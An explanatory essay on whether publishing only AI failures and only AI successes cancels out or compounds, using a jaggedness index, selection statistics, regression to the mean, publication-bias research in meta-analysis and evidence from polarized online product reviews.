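# Do hunting for AI failures and showcasing AI successes cancel out or compound?

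## The question and the ideas it needs

Much of what people hear about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of examples somebody chose. Failure hunting means searching for tasks or prompts on which an AI system does badly and reporting those. Showcase selection means reporting only a system's most impressive results. Both happen all the time, often with the same system in the same week, and both leave out ordinary results. They distort the public picture of AI in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious whether the distortions cancel out or compound.

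In November 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a "frontier model for your hardest projects". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, Astra scored 5.2 points above its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. Astra also gained 9 percentage points on a science test, and OpenAI believes it is the best model in the world for scientists. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup.

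Early testers, by contrast, complained that the same model got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before it had finished the job and gave confusing answers, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience of using the model could be better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to each major release, found them mostly negative this time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

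Both descriptions can be true. A reader who has seen only these two can't tell whether Astra is an excellent system with some flaws or an unreliable one with good publicity. The reader also can't tell how much of the contrast comes from Astra and how much from the people who picked the examples.

### Who looks for failures, and who for successes

A peak is a task on which a system does unusually well compared with people, and a trough is a task on which it does unusually badly. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) gives an example of each. In the summer of 2025, AI from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive,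 and they told him to walk.

People hunt for troughs for different reasons. Red teams, testers who attack a system on purpose, want to find dangerous or embarrassing behavior while the developer can still fix it, so nobody should expect their findings to be typical.

Test builders want room for scores to rise, because a test that every system passes can't be used to compare systems. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can solve all of ARC Prize's environments, and the group builds a new generation of the test as AI improves. Some builders of other tests go further and use adversarial filtering, which means building a test from items that a given system gets wrong.

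Attention also matters. In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted, despite several corrections, that "seventeen" contains three e's, when it contains four. The clip went viral in AI circles, and the chatbot had named GPT-6 as its underlying model, so the mistake looked like GPT-6's. But Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't in this case. Landymore responds that this may clear GPT-6 but doesn't excuse the company, since few users will know which model they are talking to. That seems to me a fair complaint about the product, but the clip is close to worthless as evidence about GPT-6.

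Companies choose most of the AI successes that get showcased, because they have something to sell. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, observes that release announcements almost always feature benchmarks (standard sets of test items), usually those on which the new system beats its competitors. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra "somewhat selected", "as always", but notes that anyone can click through to the rest. Companies can also select the first reviewers. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had got an advance look. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this good marketing that often turns out to mislead.

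A skeptic here is someone who, like Marcus, argues that AI's abilities are overstated. A promoter argues that they are great or growing fast. Neither word implies a view on AI risk. In the same post, Marcus worries that the new system is harder to monitor than earlier ones and doubts that the world is ready for it. Skeptics also acknowledge successes. Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive and saw its best puzzle results as vindicating a design idea he had defended for years.

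### What a single example leaves out

The denominator is the number of tasks, prompts or attempts from which someone chose a reported example. Without it, a success or a failure is very hard to interpret. A clip of a chatbot miscounting letters looks the same whether the chatbot makes that mistake once in three tries, which is a serious problem, or once in ten thousand, which is a minor one.

*DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, makes it unusually easy to see how many attempts lie behind a result. It tests AI models by having them steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones. The leaderboard lists each model's best result from up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra is listed at 100% because it finished the course on its second attempt, after getting 49% of the way on its first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 managed 9%, then 10%, then 45%. All the attempts take place in one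 continuous chat, so a later run can benefit from an earlier one, and the improvement may not be luck. Where luck does play a part, a result picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme when the test is repeated, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Either way, "it can drive the course" and "it got about halfway" are both accurate reports of GPT-6 Astra's performance, based on different attempts.

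Elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a system's best performance, matters as much as the number of tries. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, for less money, with the other, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize published both figures together, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 99.9% was the one that spread, usually beside 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. Constantin admits that the outlet's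 own launch coverage had carried the mismatched pair.

### Jaggedness, and a way to measure it

A capability profile lists a system's performance on each task or skill. Jaggedness is how uneven that profile is, measured against human performance on the same tasks. The word goes back to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who used it in a 2023 study of consultants working with AI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others. Metz quotes him as judging both "by human standards".

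Those last three words matter. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant but can't do the rest of the accountant's job. Nobody finds this eerie, because nobody expects a calculator to have both abilities. Mitchell notes that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Chatbots talk like people, but their skill at one thing doesn't predict skill at similar ones in the same way.

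Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a number. The team, at Google DeepMind, starts from the point that human abilities are uneven too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern therefore counts as smooth, and only departures from that pattern count as jagged. For each task *i*, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

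$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The result, a z-score, is how many human standard deviations better or worse the model does than the average person. The outer part of the formula clips it at a limit *C*, for example 3. Without clipping, one task on which a machine is a million times better than people would outweigh everything else in the profile.

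The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of those clipped scores across all *N* tasks, where *z̄′* is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

*J* ranges from 0 to *C* and measures only how unevenly a system compares with people across tasks. If the margin is the same on every task, *J* is 0, whether the system trails people or beats them.

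Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The mathematics task is the AIME, a 15-problem contest for strong school students. People averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or +1.99. The visual reasoning task is ARC-AGI-1, an early predecessor of the puzzle games above. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average about 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so *J* = 1.50.

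For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the same arithmetic gives an average of 1.38 and a *J* of 0.91. The model improved a little in mathematics and much more in visual reasoning, so its average rose and its scores across areas became more even.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, without endorsing the two benchmarks, and 1.50 is not a reliable measure of Gemini 2.5 Pro's jaggedness. Two tasks are far too few, and these two suit the illustration because their results point in opposite directions, which makes them a poor sample of the model's profile. The mathematics score also compares the model with contestants who are already good at mathematics, while the visual score compares it with a broader human average. Against ordinary adults, most of whom would solve almost nothing on the AIME, the mathematics score would probably reach the maximum of 3. *J* would then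 be about 2.01, even though the model had not changed.

The choice of tasks matters just as much, because each choice could give the same system a different *J*. Morris and colleagues suggest that a profile could cover ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, practical skills (one European catalogue lists about 14,000), or the tasks people use AI for.

Morris and colleagues note that tasks on which a model departs from human performance in opposite directions do not cancel out in the index, *J*. A z-score of +2 on one task and −2 on another average to zero, which looks human, but *J* for the pair is 2. This is true of any tasks put into the formula, and it leaves open what happens when people with an interest in the outcome choose them.

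Morris and colleagues also separate benchmarked jaggedness, which developers measure with tests, from perceived jaggedness, which users experience. The two can differ because users vary in their skill at prompting, because the product around the model changes what it can do, or because the tests don't resemble the tasks people bring. In Husk's clip, the product caused the difference. Apparent jaggedness, a separate idea, is the unevenness suggested by the examples people see, rather than the unevenness of the whole profile. Somebody who has never used a chatbot hasn't experienced its jaggedness, but may have a vivid impression of it from examples such as the Olympiad medal and the car left at home.

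### Three questions in one

"Do they cancel or compound?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question concerns the average level of ability, *z̄′* in the notation above. Failure hunting alone invites underclaiming (implying that AI systems are less capable than they are), while showcase selection alone invites overclaiming. When both happen, does the average of the published examples land near the average of the whole profile? That may depend on how many examples each side supplies and how extreme those examples are.

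Another question concerns the spread, *J*, and is about how uneven the examples are compared with the profile they came from. A correct average would not answer it. People practice two-tailed selection when they report results from both extremes of a distribution more often than results from its middle.

The last concerns what a given audience comes to believe, which no formula for a profile includes. Marcus's subscribers and the people who watched OpenAI's launch video saw different samples. Someone who saw both might dismiss the company's figures as advertising and remember the e's in "seventeen", or might dismiss the e's as a stunt and remember the 99.9%. A more careful reader might ask both sides how many attempts they made.

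## What statistics says about reporting only the best and the worst

The questions about the average and the spread have exact answers once we specify the whole profile and how each side picks from it. Real profiles don't fit any formula exactly, so it helps to solve a simple case first and then see which parts of the answer still hold when the assumptions change.

Suppose that a system's human-relative scores across tasks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the true jaggedness index, *J*, is also 1. For a system with a different *J*, every distance below is multiplied by *J*. Suppose also that promoters publish the best 5% of results, failure hunters publish the worst 5%, and nobody publishes the rest. For now, luck plays no part, so repeating a task always gives the same score.

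### Each side alone, then both together

On a bell curve, the best 5% begins at a cutoff *c* that lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The results beyond the cutoff have an average of their own, *h*. It equals the height of the curve at the cutoff, *φ(c)*, divided by the share of results beyond it, *p*:

$$h=\frac{\varphi(c)}{p}=\frac{0.1031}{0.05}=2.06$$

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of those results around their own average is

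$$1+ch-h^2=1+3.393-4.255=0.138$$

This corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.37. The results bunch together because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. Half of the best 5% lie between 1.645 and 1.96.

Somebody who hears only from promoters therefore overestimates the system's level of performance by about two standard deviations. They also underestimate how uneven it is, because it looks superb at everything. The failure hunters' audience sees a system that is bad at everything, by about the same amount each time, so neither audience has any reason to call AI jagged.

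Now give a reader equal numbers of examples from both sides. The errors in the average cancel exactly, because one group of examples sits 2.06 above the truth and the other 2.06 below. The variance of the pool is the small variance within each group plus the squared distance of each group from the middle:

$$0.138+4.255=1+ch=4.39$$

The standard deviation of the reported examples is 2.10, so someone who reads both sides gets the average right but sees a system about twice as uneven as the real one. About 97% of the variance in these examples comes from the distance between the two groups, and the 90% of tasks between them are missing.

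The 5% is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Pickier publishers make each side look smoother and the combination look more jagged.

| Share each side publishes | Error in the average, one side alone | Apparent *J*, one side alone | Apparent *J*, both sides equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.49 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.41 | 1.80 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 2.10 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.31 | 2.68 |

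Psychologists sometimes select people the way promoters and failure hunters together select tasks, by keeping only the two extremes. In 1900 Alfred Binet studied the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32 and left out the other 21. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviews a century of such studies. Researchers use this approach because, for a fixed number of people tested, taking them from the two ends makes a real relationship easier to detect. The paper's formula for the gain in sensitivity is the same square root as above, and it gives 2.10 for the outer 5% at each end.

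The drawback is that standardized measures of the relationship's strength come out too high, "inflated dramatically" in a phrase they borrow from an earlier critic. They repeat the methodologist Feldt's 1961 warning that extreme groups can help to decide whether an effect exists but not how large it is. Similarly, if an AI system reliably solves Olympiad problems and reliably fails at something a child can do, its abilities are uneven, even if someone picked those examples because they were extreme. But we can learn very little from the two examples about how uneven its abilities are.

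Looking only at the extremes also makes explanations seem stronger than they are. Suppose that AI does somewhat better on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that the correlation between checkability and performance is 0.30 across all tasks. If we kept only the 5% of tasks where AI performs best and the 5% where it performs worst, the correlation would be about 0.55. A theory of what AI is good at that is based on famous successes and failures will therefore fit those examples much better than it fits other tasks.

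### Unequal sides and ordinary results

Nothing ensures that promoters and failure hunters supply the same number of examples. If a share *w* of the pool is peaks and the rest is troughs, the pool's average is (2*w* − 1)*h*, and its variance is 4.39 minus the square of that average. With 70% peaks, the average is 0.83 too high and the standard deviation is 1.93.

A moderate imbalance therefore stops the errors in the average from cancelling but barely reduces the exaggeration of jaggedness. The reader now overrates the system by most of a standard deviation and still thinks it is nearly twice as uneven as it is. The average comes out right only if the two sides happen to balance, but the pool looks more uneven than the real profile until one side supplies about 95% of the examples.

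Readers also see some ordinary results. They use chatbots themselves, and some organizations test every model on the same tasks and publish everything. Let a share *s* of what a reader sees come from the two-sided selection and the rest be a random sample of the whole profile. The variance is then

$$1+s\,ch=1+3.39\,s$$

The apparent *J* is 1.08 if 5% of the reports are selected, 1.30 if 20% are, and 1.64 if 50% are. An exaggeration of 8% hardly matters. Including ordinary results is a good remedy, but it takes many of them, since even four for every selected example leave an exaggeration of 30%.

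Ordinary results do something odder to a one-sided feed. Take a reader who follows only promoters, but whose promoters also pass on some run-of-the-mill results. The variance of what that reader sees is

$$1+s\,ch-s^2h^2$$

When every result is a showcase result (*s* = 1), the variance is 0.138, as before. It rises as ordinary results are added, passes the true value when showcase results make up about 80% of the feed, and peaks at 1.68 when they make up 40%. At that point the apparent *J* is 1.29, and the reader sees mostly middling results with a large group of brilliant ones far above them. The AI therefore looks uniformly superb only when almost all the results shown are successes. A mix of showcase and ordinary results can exaggerate both the AI's level and its jaggedness, even if nobody is hunting for failures.

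The other doubtful assumption is the bell curve. Suppose instead that a system does a little better than its average on most tasks but has a long tail of terrible results (an exponential curve turned backwards, with the same standard deviation of 1). Its best 5% of tasks average only 0.97 above the overall mean, because the top scores are close together, while its worst 5% average 3.00 below. Pooling the two in equal numbers gives an average that is 1.01 too low and an apparent *J* of 2.11. Equal numbers therefore no longer guarantee cancellation, because the average shifts toward the longer tail. The spread still roughly doubles, almost exactly as it did with the bell curve.

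With other distributions of scores, the exaggeration can be less than double. If scores spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the extreme 5% at each end make the system look 1.65 times as uneven as it is. If the system is excellent at half of all tasks and hopeless at the other half, there is no middle to leave out, and two-tailed selection gives the correct *J*. This is the limiting case, because equal selection from both ends of a symmetrical profile can never make it look smoother than it is. Clipping in the index also limits the exaggeration. If *J* can't exceed 3, a system with a true *J* of 1.6 can't look twice as uneven as it is.

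### The gap grows with the search

Much of the talk about jaggedness rests on one astonishing success and one ridiculous failure, which is cruder evidence than a pool of examples. The gap between the best and worst results depends on how many tasks people tried.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the average distance between the highest and lowest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.13 standard deviations for 2 draws, 3.08 for 10 and 5.02 for 100. The paper's large-sample formula gives about 6.5 for 1,000. By these figures, the gap between a system's best and worst known results more than doubles when people go from trying 10 tasks to trying 1,000, even if the system has not changed.

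Each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the expected best result by less than the one before. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the expected best of *n* draws is at most the square root of 2 ln *n* standard deviations above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. That limit rises very slowly but never levels off, so on a true bell curve, someone who keeps looking can always find a worse failure.

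This makes it risky to track jaggedness over time by comparing headlines. Suppose a company releases a new model half as uneven as the old one, and a larger, more practiced public tries 1,000 tasks on it, compared with 10 on the old one. The gap between the best and worst results would be about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for the old model in the same units. Anyone who looked only at the extremes would miss a large improvement.

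The two sides may also search with different effort, and one example from each gives a balanced picture only if they search equally hard. If a company picks its best result from 10 tasks while users pick the worst from 1,000, the company's example will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the users' example about 3.2 below. The midpoint between them is then 0.85 standard deviations below the average.

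The number of different tasks is what matters here. A thousand requests to count the letters in a word are close to a single task, because a system that fails one will probably fail many. Someone who reports trying 1,000 prompts may have tried far fewer different tasks.

If someone calculates *J* from only two tasks, it equals half the gap between the scores, because each score lies that far from their average. For a random pair, *J* averages 0.56 of the true spread, so two random tasks give a poor and usually too low estimate of unevenness. For the most extreme pair out of 100 tasks, *J* averages 2.5 times the true spread, which is more than four times the average for a random pair. A reader who sees only the two tasks can't tell whether they were chosen at random or because they were the extremes.

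Morris and colleagues calculated an illustrative *J* of 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro from two tests. Suppose someone quoted it as a finding. Ignoring the clipping, a random pair of tasks would typically give 1.50 if the true spread were about 2.7, but the most extreme pair of 100 would typically give the same figure if the true spread were about 0.6. A system with the larger spread would be very unlike a person, while one with the smaller spread would be fairly close to one.

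### How much of the gap is luck

So far, every result has been a fixed property of the task. But a language model given the same question twice can get it right once and wrong once, so people who publish extremes will pick up lucky successes and unlucky failures along with the repeatable ones.

Suppose that half of the variance in single results comes from real differences between tasks and half from luck. On average, half of an extreme result's distance from the mean is then due to luck, which doesn't carry over to a repeat test. When the same tasks are tested again, the promoters' examples fall on average from 2.06 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the failure hunters' examples rise from 2.06 to 1.03 below it, and half of the published gap disappears, even though the model hasn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a model seem to have improved at the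 things people mocked it for, or make it seem that its maker has made it worse at the things people admired.

Retesting removes only part of the exaggeration. In this example the true spread between tasks is 0.71, but the published single results suggest 2.10, about three times as much. If somebody retests every published example until luck averages out, the apparent spread falls to 1.16, which is still 1.6 times the true value. More retesting won't reduce it further, because the remaining exaggeration comes from the choice of tasks, and only results from tasks that weren't chosen can correct that.

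The "half" is an illustration, and the real share will differ between models and kinds of task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out how to separate the two parts. For a model that answers questions once each,

$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance between questions}+\text{variance between tries}$$

The first part reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. The second part, luck, reflects how much its answers to the same question vary, and it shrinks when results are averaged over repeated tries. Using data on more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang finds that luck is typically the larger part when comparing two models on the same questions. This doesn't show that luck explains most of the gap between a single model's peaks and troughs, because the effect of questions that are hard for both models largely cancels out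 in a comparison but remains in a single model's profile.

In the extreme case, luck alone can fill both lists. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks that people find equally hard. If it tries each task once, it will succeed at about 700 and fail at about 300. A failure hunter can then publish a list of 300 things that AI can't do, and a promoter can publish a list of 700 that it can. Each entry accurately records what happened, but the two lists together are no evidence of jaggedness, because the system was equally good at every task.

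A second system might always succeed on 700 of the tasks and always fail on the other 300. One try per task can't distinguish it from the first system, because the totals and the total variance (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) are the same. Yet the variance comes entirely from luck in the first system and entirely from differences between tasks in the second.

A second try will. Here are the expected results for both systems and for one in between, which succeeds 95% of the time on half the tasks and 45% on the other half.

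| System | Successes on the first try | Earlier failures that succeed on a retry | Earlier successes that succeed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 95% on half, 45% on the other half | 700 of 1,000 | 49% | 79% |
| Always succeeds on 700, never on 300 | 700 of 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The difference between the last two columns equals the share of the variance that comes from the tasks, which is none for the flat system, 30% for the one in between, and all of it for the last. Two tries per task are therefore enough to estimate how much of the apparent unevenness is real, as long as people retest the successes as well as the failures. In practice people are much keener to retest failures, and doing only that can mislead. The in-between system repeats nearly 80% of its successes but only half of its failures, so its failures are not just bad luck,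 as the retested failures alone might suggest.

More tries per task give better evidence. If each task is run ten times, the flat system will get most of them right six, seven or eight times. The chance that it fails a given task all ten times is about six in a million, so a task with ten straight failures is almost certainly a real trough. Ten straight successes are weaker evidence, since the flat system will manage them on about 28 of the 1,000 tasks. The attempts also have to be independent. Wang points out that this is easier to arrange with language models than with people, because a model can answer the same question afresh, while a person can't completely forget having answered it. The driving test in which every attempt took place in one continuous chat did not have this advantage.

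Repeated tries can also make matters worse if people report only the most striking one. If a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time, a person who tries it five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success and at least one failure. The same system's attempts at the same task can then appear in both a showcase and a collection of failures without either publisher making anything up.

### What happened when researchers selected results

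Science also has a problem with selective reporting. A meta-analysis pools many studies of one question to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. These correspond to the average and spread of a capability profile. Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, ones that chance alone would rarely produce, so the studies available for pooling are a selected set.

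Augusteijn, van Aert and van Assen (2019), in *The effect of publication bias on the Q test*, calculated how one-sided selection changes the spread of results. In their simplest case, there is no real effect, all studies are the same size, and a result counts as significant if it lands in the top 5% of what chance would produce, which is the promoters' cutoff of 1.645. If journals publish only significant results, the variance falls to 0.138 of the original (they give about 15%). If journals also publish some of the non-significant studies, the variance rises, peaking at about 1.7 times the original when 7% of them are published. The variance of a promoter's mixed feed follows the same curve.

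Their full analysis varied the size of the true effect, the amount of real variation and the sizes of the studies, and they describe the consequences of selection as "large, complex, and non-linear". Selecting results that clear a fixed bar also has different effects from selecting a fixed percentage of them. If the true effect is large enough, almost every study clears the bar for significance, journals publish almost everything, and the distortion disappears. Something similar would happen to AI successes if people's standard for an impressive result stayed the same while systems improved, because promoters would end up publishing most of the profile. But that standard seems more likely to rise as systems improve.

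Researchers disagreed about whether one-sided selection typically pushes apparent heterogeneity in one direction. Jackson argued in 2006 and 2007, as Augusteijn and colleagues recount, that it can shrink or inflate heterogeneity depending on the circumstances, so there is no general rule. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) warns that selection typically gives a false impression of large effects and of homogeneity, as when promoters make AI look uniformly superb. Augusteijn and colleagues call that conclusion too general because it rested on simulations of only 50 combinations of conditions. The formulas above support Jackson's caution, since the effect of one-sided selection on apparent heterogeneity depends on how many ordinary results get reported, which is usually unknown.

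Two-sided selection is more predictable, and the closest published test of it agrees in direction with the simple model. Hönekopp and Linden (2022), in *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, simulated 1,000 meta-analyses for each of 1,440 combinations of conditions. In some, journals favored significant results only in the expected direction. In others, they favored significant results in either direction, as might happen in a field where findings that contradict accepted views are attractive. One-sided selection mostly led to underestimates of heterogeneity, and two-sided selection mostly led to overestimates. The overestimates were worst when the true average effect was zero, because published results could then fall far from zero in both directions.

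One-sided selection, however, distorted the average more than two-sided selection did. When there was no real effect, one-sided selection could push the rate of false alarms to levels that Hönekopp and Linden call catastrophic, while under two-sided selection the rate stayed close to the intended 5%. In this simulation, which was built for a different purpose, selecting in both directions cancelled out in the average but compounded in the spread.

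The errors in heterogeneity are much smaller than a doubling, however. Hönekopp and Linden judge them to be small or moderate in most conditions, and smaller overall than the errors in the average effect. One reason is that their simulated journals were fairly tolerant. Even at the strictest two-sided setting, the journals published a fifth of the non-significant results, and where no real effect exists, these can easily outnumber the significant ones. The simulations therefore resemble the diluted pools above more than the pure one. No simulation can settle whether public discussion of AI is closer to a tolerant journal or to a highlights reel, because that is an empirical question.

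The simulations also included researchers who run several analyses and submit the one with the most significant result, which is called *p*-hacking. The AI counterpart is trying several prompts or settings and reporting the most striking output. *P*-hacking raised estimates of heterogeneity, and this increase simply added to the one caused by journals' selectiveness. Effects in a field can therefore look more varied than they are, both because researchers choose what to report and because editors choose what to print.

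Opposite extremes do appear in real research. *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005) compares 44 meta-analyses of links between genes and diseases with 37 meta-analyses of clinical trials. In the genetic research, the most favorable result ever published tended to appear by the first point where results could be compared, and the least favorable by the second. The variation between studies then declined as more data came in. The clinical trials showed no such sequence. The proposed explanation is that controversy attracts both investigators and editors, and that extreme contradictions appear early in fields where people can produce data quickly. AI seems to be such a field, since almost anyone can test a chatbot in a minute. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, adds that such swings between exaggerated claims and extreme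 contradictions also occur in clinical research, though they are probably more prominent in the basic sciences.

The first result and its rebuttal don't have to be equally far from the truth. *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous* compares initial studies in intelligence research with 36 later summaries of the same effects. Without selection, the initial studies should have been too high about as often as too low. Instead, twice as many effects shrank after the first study as grew, and the average shrinkage was more than twice the average growth. In that field, at least, selection heavily favored impressive first results.

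Working backward from published extremes to the real spread is harder, because selection and real variation can explain the same data. In *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon*, Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011) found an excess of significant results among 1,167 published results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease. When they assumed that each marker had the same true effect in every study, they estimated that a non-significant result was only about 40% as likely to be published as a significant one. When they allowed true effects to differ between studies, the estimate rose to about 70%, because those differences could account for part of the excess.

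The same trade-off applies to any collection of AI triumphs and blunders. A very jagged system with mild selection could produce the collection, and so could a smoother system with heavy selection. Pfeiffer and colleagues at least knew the margin of error of every result they used, which a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake doesn't include.

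## Evidence from product reviews, where delighted and angry customers speak most

Measuring the effect of selective reporting requires the unreported results, which are usually lost. Online reviews are a partial exception. Most customers never post one, but researchers can sometimes find out what those customers thought and compare it with the public ratings. Customers who loved or hated a product tend to post most, so reviews are subject to two-tailed selection, even though nobody plans it.

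### One CD, two sets of ratings

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang collected about 4.25 million Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos for *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (2007). Five stars was by far the most common rating, and one star was more common than two, so a bar chart of the ratings looks roughly like a letter J. Even a three-star average usually meant that many people thought the product excellent and others thought it poor, while few found it average.

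That picture could be accurate if people really do love or hate most of what they buy. To find out, Hu and colleagues picked a music CD at random, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked 66 students to listen to it and rate it on a website that looked like Amazon's. The ratings from the 60 who did had a single peak in the middle, and only two students (3%) gave the CD five stars and four (7%) gave it one. On Amazon, almost half of the ratings for the same CD were five stars and 17% were one star.

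The percentages imply a standard deviation of between about 0.75 and 1.15 stars for the students' ratings and about 1.5 or 1.6 for the Amazon ratings. The Amazon ratings were therefore between 1.3 and 2.2 times as spread out as those of the students, nearly all of whom answered. The average was also higher on Amazon, at 3.54 stars against 3.12 among the students.

Hu and colleagues infer two separate biases. The first is purchasing bias. People buy what they expect to like, so those who would have hated the CD mostly never owned or reviewed it, which pushes the average rating up. The second is under-reporting bias. Buyers with strong feelings post reviews to "brag or moan", while the rest don't bother. This leaves few moderate ratings but need not change the average. The students' answers fit under-reporting bias, since those who felt more strongly about their rating also said they would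 be more willing to post it (the correlation was 0.62).

The experiment involved only sixty students and one CD, so it is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The students hadn't chosen or bought the CD, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from who buys a product rather than who posts a review.

### Choosing what to review

In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) analyzed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most reviews on most platforms were polarized, and polarization was greater where customers were more selective about what they reviewed.

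*What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) describes two of the tests behind the claim that people with extreme opinions post more. In one, people who review a lot, and so are presumably less selective about what they review, were more likely than others to post moderate ratings. In the other, an experiment, participants who had to review the last product they had used wrote less extreme reviews than those who could choose any past experience. The experiment is more convincing, since frequent reviewers may differ from other people in ways besides how selective they are.

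It is less certain how much of the J-shaped distribution self-selection explains. The same researchers called it "the main driver" in an earlier version, *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2018), but "an important driver" in the published paper. They find that it makes reviews less informative. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, reports their advice that shoppers give more weight to how many reviews a product has than to its ratings, because the number seems to track people's preferences better.

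Selection can also distort comparisons. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* examines Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and finds that the likely bias in voluntary reviews changes which industries appear to have the most satisfied workers. In the paper's randomized experiment, people who could choose whether to review their employer produced a different distribution of reviews from people who had to.

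Delighted and angry customers don't always both post reviews, however, so failures can go unreported too. Gao, Greenwood and colleagues (2015), in *Vocal Minority and Silent Majority*, compared online ratings of doctors with what the doctors' patients thought of them. The doctors whom patients rated lower were less likely to have any online rating, although many doctors had feared that the internet would fill up with complaints. The online ratings also exaggerated quality at the upper end.

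### What hotel guests said in private

The best measurement comes from a hotel group that emails its guests a satisfaction survey after they leave. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, matched 389,789 of these private ratings with any reviews the same guests posted on the company's website. The company also asked a random quarter of the guests to post a review as soon as they finished the survey.

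Karaman's estimates imply that, among guests whom nobody asked for a review, about 1.5% of those who privately rated their stay 1 out of 10 posted one, compared with 0.6% of those who rated it 10 and 0.2% of those who rated it 7. Among guests who were asked, these rates were roughly 59%, 60% and 37%. The angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as the lukewarm ones without a request, but only 1.6 times as likely with one.

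Karaman then used the estimates to simulate a typical hotel's ratings, shown here on a five-star scale with the variances converted to standard deviations.

| Whose ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the survey | 4.41 | 0.83 |
| Those who post without a request, as rated in private | 4.50 | 0.95 |
| The same people, as posted | 4.49 | 0.88 |
| Those who post if the hotel asks everyone, as rated in private | 4.52 | 0.79 |
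| The same people, as posted | 4.51 | 0.80 |

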